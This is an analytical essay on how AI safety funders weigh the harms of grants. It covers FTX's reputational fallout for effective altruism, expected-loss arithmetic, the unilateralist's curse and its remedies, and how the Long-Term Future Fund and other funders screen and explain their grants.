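Most outsiders seem not to have connected FTX with effective altruism. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 compilation, reports that only 13 of 233 students who had encountered effective altruism (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had first heard of it. In surveys of the American public, about 99% of people who knew of the movement didn't mention FTX, though the compilation gives no sample sizes for these surveys. Attitudes among those who knew of the movement stayed positive after the collapse.

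A commenter objected that these questions would miss many people who thought less of effective altruism because of FTX. Someone who first heard of the movement in a philosophy class would say so, whatever she now thought of it. It would have been better to ask whether people had any concerns about the movement. In the public surveys, people who knew about both FTX and effective altruism had opinions of the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower, though this figure is very uncertain. They may have been more critical to begin with.

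The students and the general public are also the wrong people to ask if the worry is about what a few hundred officials, journalists and machine-learning researchers think. The compilation reports secondhand that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. One author guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much others care about the movement's troubles. Nobody seems to have published a survey of officials that could settle this.

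People's actions give a gloomier picture than their statements. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) compares public data from before and after the collapse. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. New pledges to give a share of income to charity fell by about 70%. At the start of 2023, the number of people donating through EA Funds each month was about 10% lower than a year earlier, and by September it was 20% lower.

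These figures don't separate the effects of reputation from those of money. A subscriber who cancels is probably disillusioned, but a fall in new subscribers could just mean less money for advertising. Donations also depend on the economy. 80,000 Hours, the group in this comparison that matters most for AI safety recruitment, later released figures that didn't appear to show a big effect.

The scandal's effect on AI safety projects is especially hard to measure because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that many measures of activity on LessWrong, its forum, peaked in 2023, partly because of ChatGPT. Habryka thinks the FTX scandal also reduced activity there. If so, growth from ChatGPT could hide a loss of readers, and nobody knows how many readers LessWrong would have had without the scandal.

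### When a funder protects its own name

Lightcone Infrastructure's loss of Open Philanthropy's support is an example of a funder trying to avoid harm from its grantees. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. In 2024, Lightcone wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it. Open Philanthropy also couldn't use the foundation's money for "rationality community building" (work with the people around LessWrong who try to reason better), even if most of the benefit came through AI safety researchers outside that community.

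Habryka says Open Philanthropy ended the funding because it was avoiding anything that might do unacceptable damage to Moskovitz's reputation, though as far as he knew, most of its AI staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. This is a former grantee's account of a donor's motives, in an appeal for money. Lightcone knows whether it lost the funding, but is less well placed to say why. Habryka also describes a general concern about reputation, so the decision can't be attributed to FTX alone.

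This concern can be reasonable. Suppose a funder the size of Bergal's team, with $150 million of other grants, is considering a controversial grant of $1 million. The grant would do $1.5 million worth of good, but would make officials and recruits slightly warier of everything else the funder paid for. If the other grants became 0.33% less effective for a year, that loss would cancel the $500,000 surplus. For a small funder with $5 million of other grants, they would have to become 10% less effective to cancel it, so the small funder can reasonably support more controversial people.

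Policy fellowships are especially exposed because they place people in government offices. A politician who dislikes a fellowship's views on AI can attack it by pointing to who pays its fellows, without alleging that anyone broke a rule. If the offices then stop taking fellows, the programme loses its purpose, whether or not the criticism is fair. It may be fair, since the public has an interest in knowing who pays for advice to officials. A fellowship can reduce the risk by disclosing its funders and keeping them out of fellows' work, and a grantmaker can check for both before making a grant.

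### Estimating the loss in advance

An evaluator can put a rough number on the harm that a project might do to its peers:

expected loss = added chance of a scandal × number of projects exposed × average loss to each

The first term includes only the chance of a scandal that the grant adds, because some scandals would happen without it. FTX would have failed whether or not Lightcone accepted its money, so Lightcone's decision affected only its own exposure. But a programme that gives an untrustworthy person authority over students may make misconduct possible.

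In this invented example, a retreat costs $100,000 and is expected to do $150,000 worth of good. It shares a funder, a name or a venue with 40 other projects, each of which does $1 million worth of good a year. A scandal at the retreat would reduce the good those projects do by either 2% or 10% for one year.

| Added chance of a scandal | Loss to each exposed project | Expected loss | Retreat's surplus after the loss |
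|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $20,000 | $4,000 | $46,000 |
| 0.5% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 2% | $20,000 | $16,000 | $34,000 |
| 2% | $100,000 | $80,000 | −$30,000 |

If each project would lose $100,000, the break-even chance of a scandal is 1.25%. A funder who thinks the chance is well below that can fund the retreat. One who thinks it is higher might still fund it if the organisers agree to keep two adults on duty at night and have an independent person handle complaints, since these precautions cost far less than $80,000.

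A funder can count the projects that share its money and find out which ones share a venue or staff. It can estimate the chance of a scandal from its own history. If it has made 800 grants and four led to serious misconduct, the rate is 0.5%, though a project run by experienced people with proper accounts should be safer than average. The loss to each project is the hardest term to estimate. The 10 to 20% fall in EA Funds donors after FTX is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary scandal, because few scandals involve a crime on that scale or take away a major donor at the same time.

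The risk of a scandal also adds up across a portfolio. If a funder makes 200 independent grants, each with a 0.5% chance of a scandal, the chance of at least one is about 63%. The funder should expect to deal with one eventually, even if it was right to approve every grant. It would be sensible to decide beforehand who will investigate complaints and whether innocent grantees can get emergency funding.

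The same approach works for a project deciding whether to accept money from a risky donor. Suppose the donor offers $1 million, and there is a 5% chance that the donor will collapse and the project will lose 65% of the grant to repayments and legal fees, as Lightcone did. The expected cost is $32,500, so on financial grounds the project should usually accept. But if the donor collapses after the project has spent the whole grant, the project will owe $650,000 that it doesn't have. Keeping a reserve would protect it from this better than refusing the grant, unless it has reason to think the money is stolen.

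The formula multiplies an average loss by the number of projects, so it understates the damage when one event can hit almost all of them. Kidd told Haimes that other funders find it very hard to identify projects worth funding that Coefficient Giving hasn't already funded. If he is right, most good projects in AI safety share a funder, and a scandal there would leave few healthy organisations to help the others. Separating organisations legally helps a little, but those with the same donor still depend on it. Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent bodies after FTX collapsed, although it expected some friction as they set up their own operations.

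### Bergal's total

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Bergal bases her favourable view of field-building on a broader "personal best guess" that the work of groups focused on catastrophic risk has been "very positive on net", even accounting for what Bankman-Fried did. She gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how much of the benefit she thinks the FTX scandal cancelled, or whether she counted the customers' losses as well as the damage to the movement.

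Habryka's more pessimistic view of the movement's record is based on much more than scandals, so he and Bergal may agree about FTX but disagree about how much harm the movement did by speeding up AI. Bergal also recommends judging programmes individually, and readers can infer little about any one of them from her overall verdict. A fellowship with good safeguards shouldn't lose a grant because of Bankman-Fried, and the good done by other programmes shouldn't help a careless one get funded.

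### Does counting reputation make funders timid?

The main objection to weighing reputation is that it punishes people for their associations. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures didn't publish the details, and it acknowledged that knowledge of a crime isn't the only concern. There were also allegations that leaders of the movement had received warnings about Bankman-Fried's behaviour. But most people at Effective Ventures' projects had nothing to do with FTX, and a funder who avoided all of them would have given up a lot of good work for very little protection.

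Caution also does harm that nobody records. Kidd mentioned that some people in AI safety don't publish their honest beliefs because doing so would look bad, so a newcomer has to move to Berkeley or London to hear them. If funders reward this, the field will become harder to join and its mistakes harder to spot. Unusual people will also find it harder to get funding, even though worrying about advanced AI was itself eccentric until recently.

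These are good reasons not to turn down every grant that might attract criticism, but they don't justify ignoring reputation. If a scandal at one project would make another lose its access to officials, that loss is as real as an alumnus leaving for a pretraining team. The evaluator should estimate the loss and weigh it against the project's benefits. She should also distinguish a project's own conduct from its associations, because it can improve its accounts or complaints procedure but can do little about having once shared an office with somebody who later committed a crime.

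Funders should also distinguish a donor's personal losses from losses to the world. If criticism of a grant would make a donor's social life less pleasant, the donor may reasonably care, but the world loses almost nothing. If it would lead the donor to stop giving, or make his other grantees less effective, the estimate should include that loss. A funder who rejects a project for either reason should tell the applicant so, because other donors may otherwise take the rejection as a judgement on the quality of the work.

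## How funders screen for harmful projects, and the unilateralist's curse

If one funder turns a project down because it looks harmful, the applicant can take it to another. A project needs only one funder to agree, so the most optimistic funder decides whether it happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that harmful projects go ahead too often under these conditions, even when everyone wants to do good and their judgements are right on average. They called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

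One of their historical examples comes from Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, partly to hunt them. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The arithmetic

Suppose Tomas, an invented applicant, wants $40,000 to brief members of a national parliament about AI. Nobody from AI safety has approached them before, and Tomas would probably put them off the subject. The true value of his project is v, which is negative. Each of N funders sees v plus an error of her own, and pays if the result is above zero. The errors are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, which measures how far off funders typically are. Then:

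chance that somebody funds it = 1 − Φ(−v/s)^N

Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x, so Φ(−v/s) is the chance that a single funder refuses. Raising that chance to the power N gives the chance that all N funders refuse.

If v = −1 and s = 1, a typical error is about as large as the harm, and a single funder backs Tomas 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder backs him is 58% with five funders and 82% with ten. If better judgement halved the size of the errors, the chance with five funders would fall to 11%.

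Funders would rarely block a good project by mistake. If Tomas's briefings were worth +1, all five funders would refuse him only about once in 10,000 times. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) explain in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that one mistake is enough to let a harmful project through, whereas a good project fails only if everybody makes a mistake. They add that optimism bias, a separate problem, would make harmful projects even more likely.

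### What funders know about each other

Real funders' errors aren't independent, because they read the same essays and phone the same referees. If any two funders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one funder backs Tomas falls from 58% to 41% with five funders, and from 82% to 54% with ten. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance is 16% regardless of the number of funders. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make funders less likely to notice when another is wrong about a project.

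Applying to funders one at a time doesn't change the chance of getting funded if each funder ignores the earlier answers. Tomas still has a 58% chance that at least one of five funders says yes, and he can stop applying when one does. But the last funders he asks see a worse set of applications than the first, because many of the best projects already have funding.

A funder who knows about earlier refusals should be more careful. Suppose projects are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in funders' estimates have the same standard deviation. If one funder has refused Tomas because she thought his project was harmful, the next should pay only if her own estimate is above about 0.8. If four have refused, the fifth needs an estimate above 3.3. This is because the average estimate among funders who refuse a project worth exactly zero is about −0.8, and the fifth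 funder's estimate has to outweigh all four.

This holds only if the others refused because they expected harm. Funders also turn projects down because they have run out of money, the work is outside their remit, or it is just not very useful. The fifth funder therefore needs to know the reasons for the rejections, because a list without them would make her too cautious.

The basic model also overstates the risk from funders with little money, because they don't pay for everything they think is slightly better than nothing. If all five funders require an estimate above 1, the chance that one of them backs the harmful version of Tomas's project falls to 11%, while a project worth +1 still gets funded 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under similar assumptions, the best threshold is 0.54 for two decision-makers and 1 for four. Limited funding has therefore probably given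 AI safety some unintended protection against harmful projects.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is for funders to share what they know before deciding. One funder, for example, may have heard that Tomas antagonised officials in his last job. Sharing takes time, though, and people with the same facts can still disagree.

The second remedy requires no communication between funders. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner has probably overestimated it. Similarly, a funder can ask what she would think of Tomas's project if she knew she was the most enthusiastic of the five, and fund it only if it still looks good. The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 come from this reasoning. Few people could do the calculation properly, but any funder can set a higher standard for projects that several others could fund.

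The third is to defer to a group decision while continuing to disagree with it or, in the paper's phrase, "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing rule or take a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, each person can imagine how one would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

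The table applies different rules to five funders with independent errors and s = 1.

| Rule | Harmful project (v = −1) goes ahead | Good project (v = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any funder can approve it | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any funder can approve it if her estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Average estimate must be above zero | 1% | 99% |
| Any funder can veto it | Under 0.1% | 42% |
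| Any funder can veto it, but only if her estimate is below −1 | 3% | 89% |

Voting and averaging do well on both counts, but they also have to include the right people. If Tomas gave a bad briefing, the other groups hoping to work with the same parliament would suffer, and they probably have no grants to give. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote might need to include people who are affected but couldn't start the project themselves. They also point out that some people are unable to act because they decided long ago that the idea was bad. For that reason, an experienced lobbyist who chose to leave this parliament alone would be worth consulting.

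### Why a first attempt can be hard to undo

The curse is worst when nobody can reverse the mistake. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) argue that when people are very uncertain, there is often reason to avoid or delay decisions that are hard to reverse. Their examples were making the effective altruism movement's brand explicitly political and growing the movement to a large size.

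The following year, Wiblin and Lempel's *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018) gave 80,000 Hours readers similar career advice. 80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018), which announced the piece, explains that the first people in a neglected field have a disproportionate influence on its reputation and on who joins later. In the current version of Wiblin and Lempel's article, 80,000 Hours calls AI policy and strategy possibly the riskiest area it recommends, because the field's legitimacy is in dispute, success is hard to measure, and the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests. Global health is safer because it is large and established, and its results are often measurable.

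80,000 Hours describes its early promotion of "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) as a mistake. It wasn't confident that this was the best option, but the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still think earning to give is the charity's main recommendation, though it has said several times that it isn't. This is a good example of the danger in mass publicity, because journalists draw on earlier articles and most readers never return to a subject. One organisation's account of its own history can't show how common the problem is.

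Todd (2018), who had lived in China for almost a year, argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that a badly chosen first message there could harm years of later work. He saw government censorship as an additional risk. For both reasons, he advised delaying broad outreach. But people will have to revise their message whenever they start, and they may learn faster by trying it out. A funder could pay for talks to small audiences first and leave a website and press interviews until later.

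A new group in an important place can do harm by discouraging a better one. At a conference in London in 2018, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer warned that once somebody starts a national group, others are much less likely to do so. Suppose a mediocre organiser would produce 4 units of value a year for ten years, or 40 in total. A better organiser, starting two years later, would produce 10 units a year for the remaining eight years, or 80 in total. If nobody else would have started a group, the first group adds the full 40 units. But if it would keep the better organiser from starting, it does net harm in expectation whenever the chance that the better organiser would have come along is above 50%.

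Outreach to officials is similar, except that there may be only a few dozen people worth meeting. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who visits every rich donor with a half-finished idea, which makes the donors less willing to meet anyone with a similar one. Tomas could have the same effect on a parliamentary committee within a month. The damage might last only until the next election, but that is still a long time if AI is advancing quickly.

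Harmful projects can also take up other people's time. Dalton and Vollmer gave the example of Intentional Insights, an organisation whose marketing they considered spammy. Senior staff at other organisations spent hours trying to persuade it to stop. This lost time was among the bigger harms it did to the movement, and its own accounts would not have shown it.

### Screening at EA Funds

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team had also made grants under the Long-Term Future Fund, says in *Our grantmaking process* (undated) that its managers try to screen out grants with a high enough chance of doing serious harm. They worry most about work that speeds up AI significantly and work that makes dangerous AI look safe. They also want to avoid funding people who might commit academic fraud or make a field hostile to open discussion.

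One manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other managers are then invited to read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the application if the average score is above a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". Other reviewers then check approved applications on matters such as charity law, and almost all pass.

In a public Q&A, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) described the same scale, on which zero means no impact, so its managers can distinguish useless projects from harmful ones. Someone involved with the fund said that averaging scores lets an excited minority approve a grant that most of the committee would have rejected. For example, if two managers give a project 5 and three give it 1, the average is 2.6, which passes a threshold of 2.5.

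A worried minority can sometimes block a grant too. If four managers give Tomas 4 and the fifth gives him −5, the average is 2.2 and he gets nothing. But if the other four all give him 5, the average is 3 and he gets the grant despite the strongest possible objection. This is a reasonable compromise for most grants. For a project that is hard to reverse, it would be safer to discuss any strongly negative score before paying, even if the average is high enough.

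The other managers read the first manager's assessment before they score, which is a weakness because if the first manager overlooks something, the others may too. In the model, averaging five estimates lets through 1% of harmful projects worth −1 if the errors are independent, and 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The managers could avoid some of these shared errors by scoring the application before they read the assessment, then revising their scores if they want to.

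The Long-Term Future Fund's managers also considered checking whether their voting rule worked. They could have reviewed the grants on which their scores had differed most to learn whether to require more consensus or to fund anything that one manager was excited about. This would have directly tested whether the curse was affecting them. In 2020 they were reviewing past grants only informally, and thought that most were too small to justify a detailed evaluation.

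### Referrals and conditions

The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, with the applicant's permission. It also sometimes recommended projects to private donors, usually because the grant was awkward for a charity to make or took a lot of background knowledge to understand. A referral gives a project another chance of approval, so it can make the unilateralist's curse worse if the first funder had doubts and doesn't pass them on. If the first funder sends its full assessment, including the worst score, the donor is better informed than if the applicant had approached them directly.

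After payment, grantees had to submit progress reports on their spending, and anyone who applied for a renewal got a detailed review. These checks are good at catching people who do nothing but less useful against harm to others, because Tomas could spend every dollar as promised and report that he had met forty members of parliament. A renewal review would also come after he had made his first impression on them.

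Conditions that apply before the money is spent would be more useful for a project like his. A funder could release $5,000 for three trial briefings, then ask an experienced lobbyist to speak to the people who attended. She could also ask the applicant to avoid the press until those conversations have taken place. With little extra effort, funders can use the application form to ask who has already turned the project down, what reasons they gave, and who would be worse off if it failed.

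### The other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund temporarily hires people to investigate applications. One person who has sometimes done this work said that these hires spend a month or two on it, then direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. He was discussing a hiring appeal that Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder, published in May 2026. He couldn't see how the Survival and Flourishing Fund's approach could work while Coefficient had too few grantmakers to spend its money.

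The team leader who wrote the appeal gave mostly harmless reasons for funding gaps, such as an organisation wanting money from more than one source or waiting for Coefficient to review it. But for some of the other fund's recent grantees, he had "specific information that makes me bearish", and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same grants. This is the situation in the model. One funder has a reason for doubt, another funder pays, and it is unclear whether the second knew of that reason. He may have meant only that those grantees were ineffective, not harmful, in which case only the money is lost. Another participant suggested that Coefficient tell the other fund which of its reasons applied to which applicant, which would address both possibilities.

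Manifund's system of personal budgets is closer to the basic model than a committee is. If ten people each have a budget and any of them can approve a grant to Tomas, he can be funded even if the other nine refuse. How much this matters depends on what Manifund checks before it pays and on whether the ten can see one another's refusals. Letting people decide independently also helps good projects that a committee would find too strange.

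Coefficient Giving can sometimes skip the application stage. In a recruitment post from late 2025, it described "active grantmaking", in which its staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it, and persuade someone suitable to run it. This avoids having an applicant go from funder to funder until one agrees. But the person who thought of the project may also judge it, and nobody outside Coefficient has had a chance to refuse. One of the gaps on Coefficient's list is policy advice and advocacy in important countries where little of it exists. Projects there would be first attempts of the kind Dalton and Vollmer warned about, so someone who had no part in the design should review them.

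### Vetoes block good projects too

Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the same problem in reverse, because when any one person can stop a project, the most pessimistic person decides whether it goes ahead. For example, any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution that the rest support.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one funder can veto a project. Five funders would block a project worth +1 in 58% of cases, and ten would block it in 82%. Dalton and Vollmer recommended a majority vote over unanimity for this reason. A funder might still prefer vetoes if funding a bad project would be catastrophic and missing a good one would do little harm, but that isn't true of most field-building grants.

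80,000 Hours gives less strict advice, which is to drop a project if, after discussion, a significant minority of informed people expect it to do significant harm. People who only think it won't achieve much don't count. In the table, limiting vetoes to estimates below −1 raises a good project's chance of getting through from 42% to 89%, because very few people are that wrong about it. Requiring two such objections instead of one would raise that chance to over 99%, but a harmful project would then get through 19% of the time.

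80,000 Hours also worries that the people who follow this advice will be the cautious ones, who need it least. That would make the advice less effective, but it would still help. If four of the five funders raise their bar to 1 and the fifth keeps approving anything above zero, the harmful version of Tomas's project has a 23% chance of being funded. That is twice the chance if all five raised their bar, but well below the original 58%.

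### Is unilateral action usually good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, that much of the progress people now admire came from individuals who ignored the majority. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably wouldn't have voted to release them.

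They reply that people may remember the successes and forget the failures. They also suggest that past societies were so hostile to dissent that a bias towards individual action did some good, and that modern science, which rewards originality, may no longer need it. This is plausible, but the answer then depends on whether people in a particular field are too timid or too bold.

AI safety has at least one example that favours funding a project despite other funders' doubts. The Long-Term Future Fund's team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explanatory videos, when other funders were sceptical of this kind of public communication. The team now considers it one of its better grants and says the videos have given hundreds of thousands of people accurate information about AI risk. The team is judging its own decision, and it can't know how many viewers the videos put off. Still, a rule that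 let sceptical funders veto mass publicity might have stopped the videos.

In the 2020 Q&A, some people close to the fund thought it had become too cautious. One said pressure towards lower-risk grants had greatly reduced its expected value. A donor added that he would have listed quite a few of the April 2019 grants he now thought good among the most suspicious-looking. Another person involved with the fund, though, thought some grants from that round had been mistakes. A first impression that a grant looks odd is therefore weak evidence of harm, and a screener should be able to say who would suffer and how.

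### Too few grantmakers

Screening takes time that the field's grantmakers don't have. Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion of AI grants with Good Ventures' money in 2026. It told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually meant leaving that money unspent for another year. It often hired fewer people than planned, and extended the deadline for this hiring round because too few had applied.

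A grantmaker who allocates $30 million a year allocates about $130,000 per working day. If she spends half a day asking other people about Tomas, $65,000 of other grants may have to wait. Suppose they wait a year and lose a fifth of their value, which is the discount the Center for AI Safety applied to later research. The check then loses $13,000 of value. If bad briefings would do $2 million worth of damage to other policy groups, the check is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that damage by at least 0.65 percentage points. For a reading group that could do at most $50,000 of damage, the check would have to lower the chance by 26 points, which a half-day check is unlikely to do.

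A funder can therefore save most of the time spent consulting others by doing it only for projects that could do a lot of damage and would be hard to reverse. Grant size is a poor guide to which projects these are, since Tomas's $40,000 could do more harm than $1 million for research salaries. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks that a few university events need little vetting, but that a campaign for a major change in government policy needs a lot.

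The Transformative AI Fund, which is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, will have to draw this line with a new full-time team of only two people, a head of fund and a programme officer, whom EA Funds was still hiring when it announced the fund. EA Funds wants the fund to be fast and tolerant of failure, partly because applicants who wait too long may take a safe job or start a PhD instead. The announcement promises quarterly reports but contains nothing specific about screening for harm. If only these two people scored an application, averaging their estimates would let through 8% of harmful projects worth −1, compared with 1% for five people. Asking two or three outsiders about the riskiest applications would remove much of the difference.

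The fund can tolerate failure without tolerating harm. If it gives $25,000 to a pilot that attracts nobody, it loses the money and learns something. A pilot that turns a parliament against AI safety does far more damage, and to people who had no say in the grant. The fund can approve a pilot within days if it risks only the grant money, and spend another week on one that could harm others.

### One dominant funder, or many?

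Over half of AI safety's philanthropic money comes from Coefficient, whereas most discussions of the curse assume many independent funders. A project that needs $5 million a year may have only one realistic source. If that funder's bar is 1, it will refuse half the projects worth exactly 1, and nobody else can correct the mistake. Tomas, who needs $40,000, could try several funds and any number of private donors. The curse is therefore mainly a problem for cheap projects, while a single funder can come close to vetoing an expensive one.

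More consultation could make the second problem worse. If Coefficient's doubts reach every smaller funder and they all defer to it, they will repeat its mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues raise a related concern in the 2013 version, that helping powerful groups coordinate may increase their power. Funders can reduce the risk of spreading mistakes by sharing facts instead of verdicts. Another funder can check the claim that "Two officials complained about his last briefing", and Tomas can respond to it, whereas "We have concerns" is too vague to check or answer and could damage his reputation for years.

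Coefficient says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety in the next several years. This will give applicants more people to ask for funding. Coefficient already advises dozens of other funders, so many of the new donors' judgements may come from Coefficient. Others will be new to the field and won't know which projects earlier funders refused, or why.

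Whether another independent funder helps or harms a field depends on how high its bar is. Suppose a field has one funder and gains a second. If both approve anything they judge to be above zero, the second funder makes a project worth −1 and a project worth +1 each 13 percentage points more likely to get funded. If both require an estimate above 1, it adds only 2 points for the harmful project and 25 for the good one. A second funder with high standards is therefore very valuable, as long as it doesn't lower them when it has more money than it can easily spend.

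## What published grant rationales say about harm

Funders decide most applications in private, so outsiders can judge how they weighed harms only from what they publish afterwards. Since 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund has explained many of its grants in short essays, usually written by the manager who most wanted to make the grant.

### Eighteen explanations from one fund

The table covers 18 of these write-ups. Two date from 2019, seven come from the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report (2021), and five come from its *July 2021* report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues). The other four concern grants made between January 2022 and April 2023. Each grant paid to train people, bring them together or support newcomers, mostly in AI safety. The write-ups were chosen for variety, not at random, and all concern one funder, so they show how some grantmakers have written about harm but not how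 common these approaches are. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund's donors may write quite differently.

"Harm" means the manager, or the applicant in text the fund published, described the effect as a possible downside, even if the manager then judged it small. "Benefit" means someone described it as an advantage. "Estimate" means the manager put a number on it. A dash means nobody mentioned it. The community column covers effects on the field beyond the participants' own work.

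| Grant | Published or made | Alumni do capabilities work | An AI developer gains staff or standing | Community | Reputation | Other work loses people or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | April 2019 | – | – | Harm | – | – |
| AI Safety Camp | August 2019 | – | – | Harm | – | Harm |
| AI Safety Camp | May 2021 | – | – | Harm | – | Harm |
| Online course on the economics of AI | May 2021 | – | – | Harm | Harm | – |
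| New AI safety lab at Cambridge | May 2021 | – | – | Benefit | – | – |
| Funding for a whole PhD | May 2021 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Extra money for an Oxford PhD student | May 2021 | – | – | Harm | Harm | – |
| Swiss summer research programme | May 2021 | – | – | Benefit | – | – |
| SPARC, a programme for high-school students | May 2021 | – | – | – | – | – |
| GovAI's move out of Oxford University | July 2021 | – | – | Benefit | Harm | – |
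| Four extra places on a Swiss summer programme | July 2021 | – | – | Harm | – | – |
| Part-time PhD for a Johns Hopkins researcher | July 2021 | – | Benefit | – | – | Harm |
| Master's degree in machine learning | July 2021 | – | – | Harm | – | – |
| One-to-one support for newcomers | July 2021 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MATS | 2022–23 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Workshop in Japan | 2022–23 | – | Estimate | Benefit | – | – |
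| Event for winners of a research contest | 2022–23 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Blog readers' meetups | 2022–23 | – | – | Harm | – | – |

The managers wrote about the community in 12 of the 18 cases, and in eight of those they or the applicant raised a possible harm. They seldom discussed the other effects, and nobody mentioned alumni going into capabilities work. In five cases, including MATS, they raised none of the five effects. The only drawback they noted in MATS was that fellows have fewer natural routes into a supervised job than interns do.

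The grant for a master's degree is the clearest case where capabilities work might have come up. Andrei Alexandru was a software engineer who wanted to move into machine learning and eventually AI safety, and the fund paid $27,645 towards his fees at Cambridge. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the application, saw no strongly negative signs that Alexandru "would end up negatively affecting the field". That might include the risk that Alexandru would join a pretraining team, or Hubinger may have been thinking only of poor research.

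Hubinger also assessed an application from Aryeh Englander, who requested $100,000 to work half-time at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory while doing a PhD. Hubinger acknowledged that the laboratory would lose work that might have been directly useful. He supported the grant because the laboratory could become a major player in AI, and he wanted people there who understood safety. He didn't discuss whether the training might also make Englander better able to help the laboratory build more powerful systems.

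None of the three write-ups in the last column deals with a loss to another cause. Adam Gleave came closest when he wrote about the grant to the Oxford student, who had been joint first author of a *Science* paper on which government measures worked against COVID-19. Gleave thought this looked like good work in the short term but was unconvinced that it helped the long-term future. He saw about a 25% chance that the student wouldn't turn to more relevant topics within three years, and said that he would then regret the grant. He didn't consider that epidemiology might lose out if the student did change topics.

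### A camp funded three times

The AI Safety Camp lets applicants try safety research in small teams. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for it in April 2019 despite two worries about harm. Reviews of earlier camps suggested that interpersonal conflict had spoiled the experience for many participants, and he thought a more serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do great damage. He also worried that, because Europe had few alternatives, the camp might become the centre of AI safety there and cause lasting problems if it wasn't good enough. He wanted to talk more with the organisers before renewing the grant.

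The organisers applied again sooner than the grantmaker had expected, and he didn't find time for that conversation. He recommended the grant anyway, although he felt least sure about it of all the grants in that round. After signing off, he learned that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event. In their application, the organisers discussed harm more explicitly than most funders do. They listed the risks of conflict at retreats and of discouraging capable people if they ran the camp badly, and they offered participants an anonymous contact outside the event.

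Habryka then promised not to fund another camp without spending significantly more time on it, so in 2021 he surveyed some past participants and spoke to alumni who had since done promising work. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, several described very substantial benefits and none had noticed substantial harm. At worst, they thought the camp had been slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done. Mentoring still seemed weak to him, but he recommended a grant of $85,000.

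This was more follow-up than most small grants justify, and it is fairly reassuring about harm to the people who attended. It is less reassuring about anyone the camp put off, because alumni who went on to do promising safety work were by definition not put off. His survey also asked how participants had benefited, which isn't the best way to find out about harm.

His view of the camp's near-monopoly changed too. In 2019, he thought the shortage of European alternatives made the grant riskier. In 2021, he gave the shortage of similar events as a reason to fund the camp, since a better one seemed unlikely to appear by itself. He also thought there was enough demand for several camps, so this one wasn't crowding out others. Both arguments can be right. If nobody else will run a camp, funding a mediocre one doesn't prevent a better one, but the mediocre camp still becomes the place where newcomers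 learn what AI safety is.

### Putting a number on harm

Only one of the 18 write-ups contains anything like an estimate of an indirect effect. Caleb Parikh assessed a request for $72,827 from Conjecture, an AI safety company, to hold a two-day workshop in Japan for about 40 people, half of them Japanese AI researchers and half safety researchers from Britain and America. Parikh liked the idea because hardly anyone had done such outreach in Japan. But he had doubts about Conjecture's leadership and wondered whether the workshop would give the company more influence than he wanted it to have.

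He also couldn't tell whether the workshop would happen without the grant, and he worried that Conjecture might use the grant for the workshop and spend what it saved on projects he liked less. Together, these concerns led him to treat the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been. He warned that the figure wasn't particularly reliable, but still recommended the grant.

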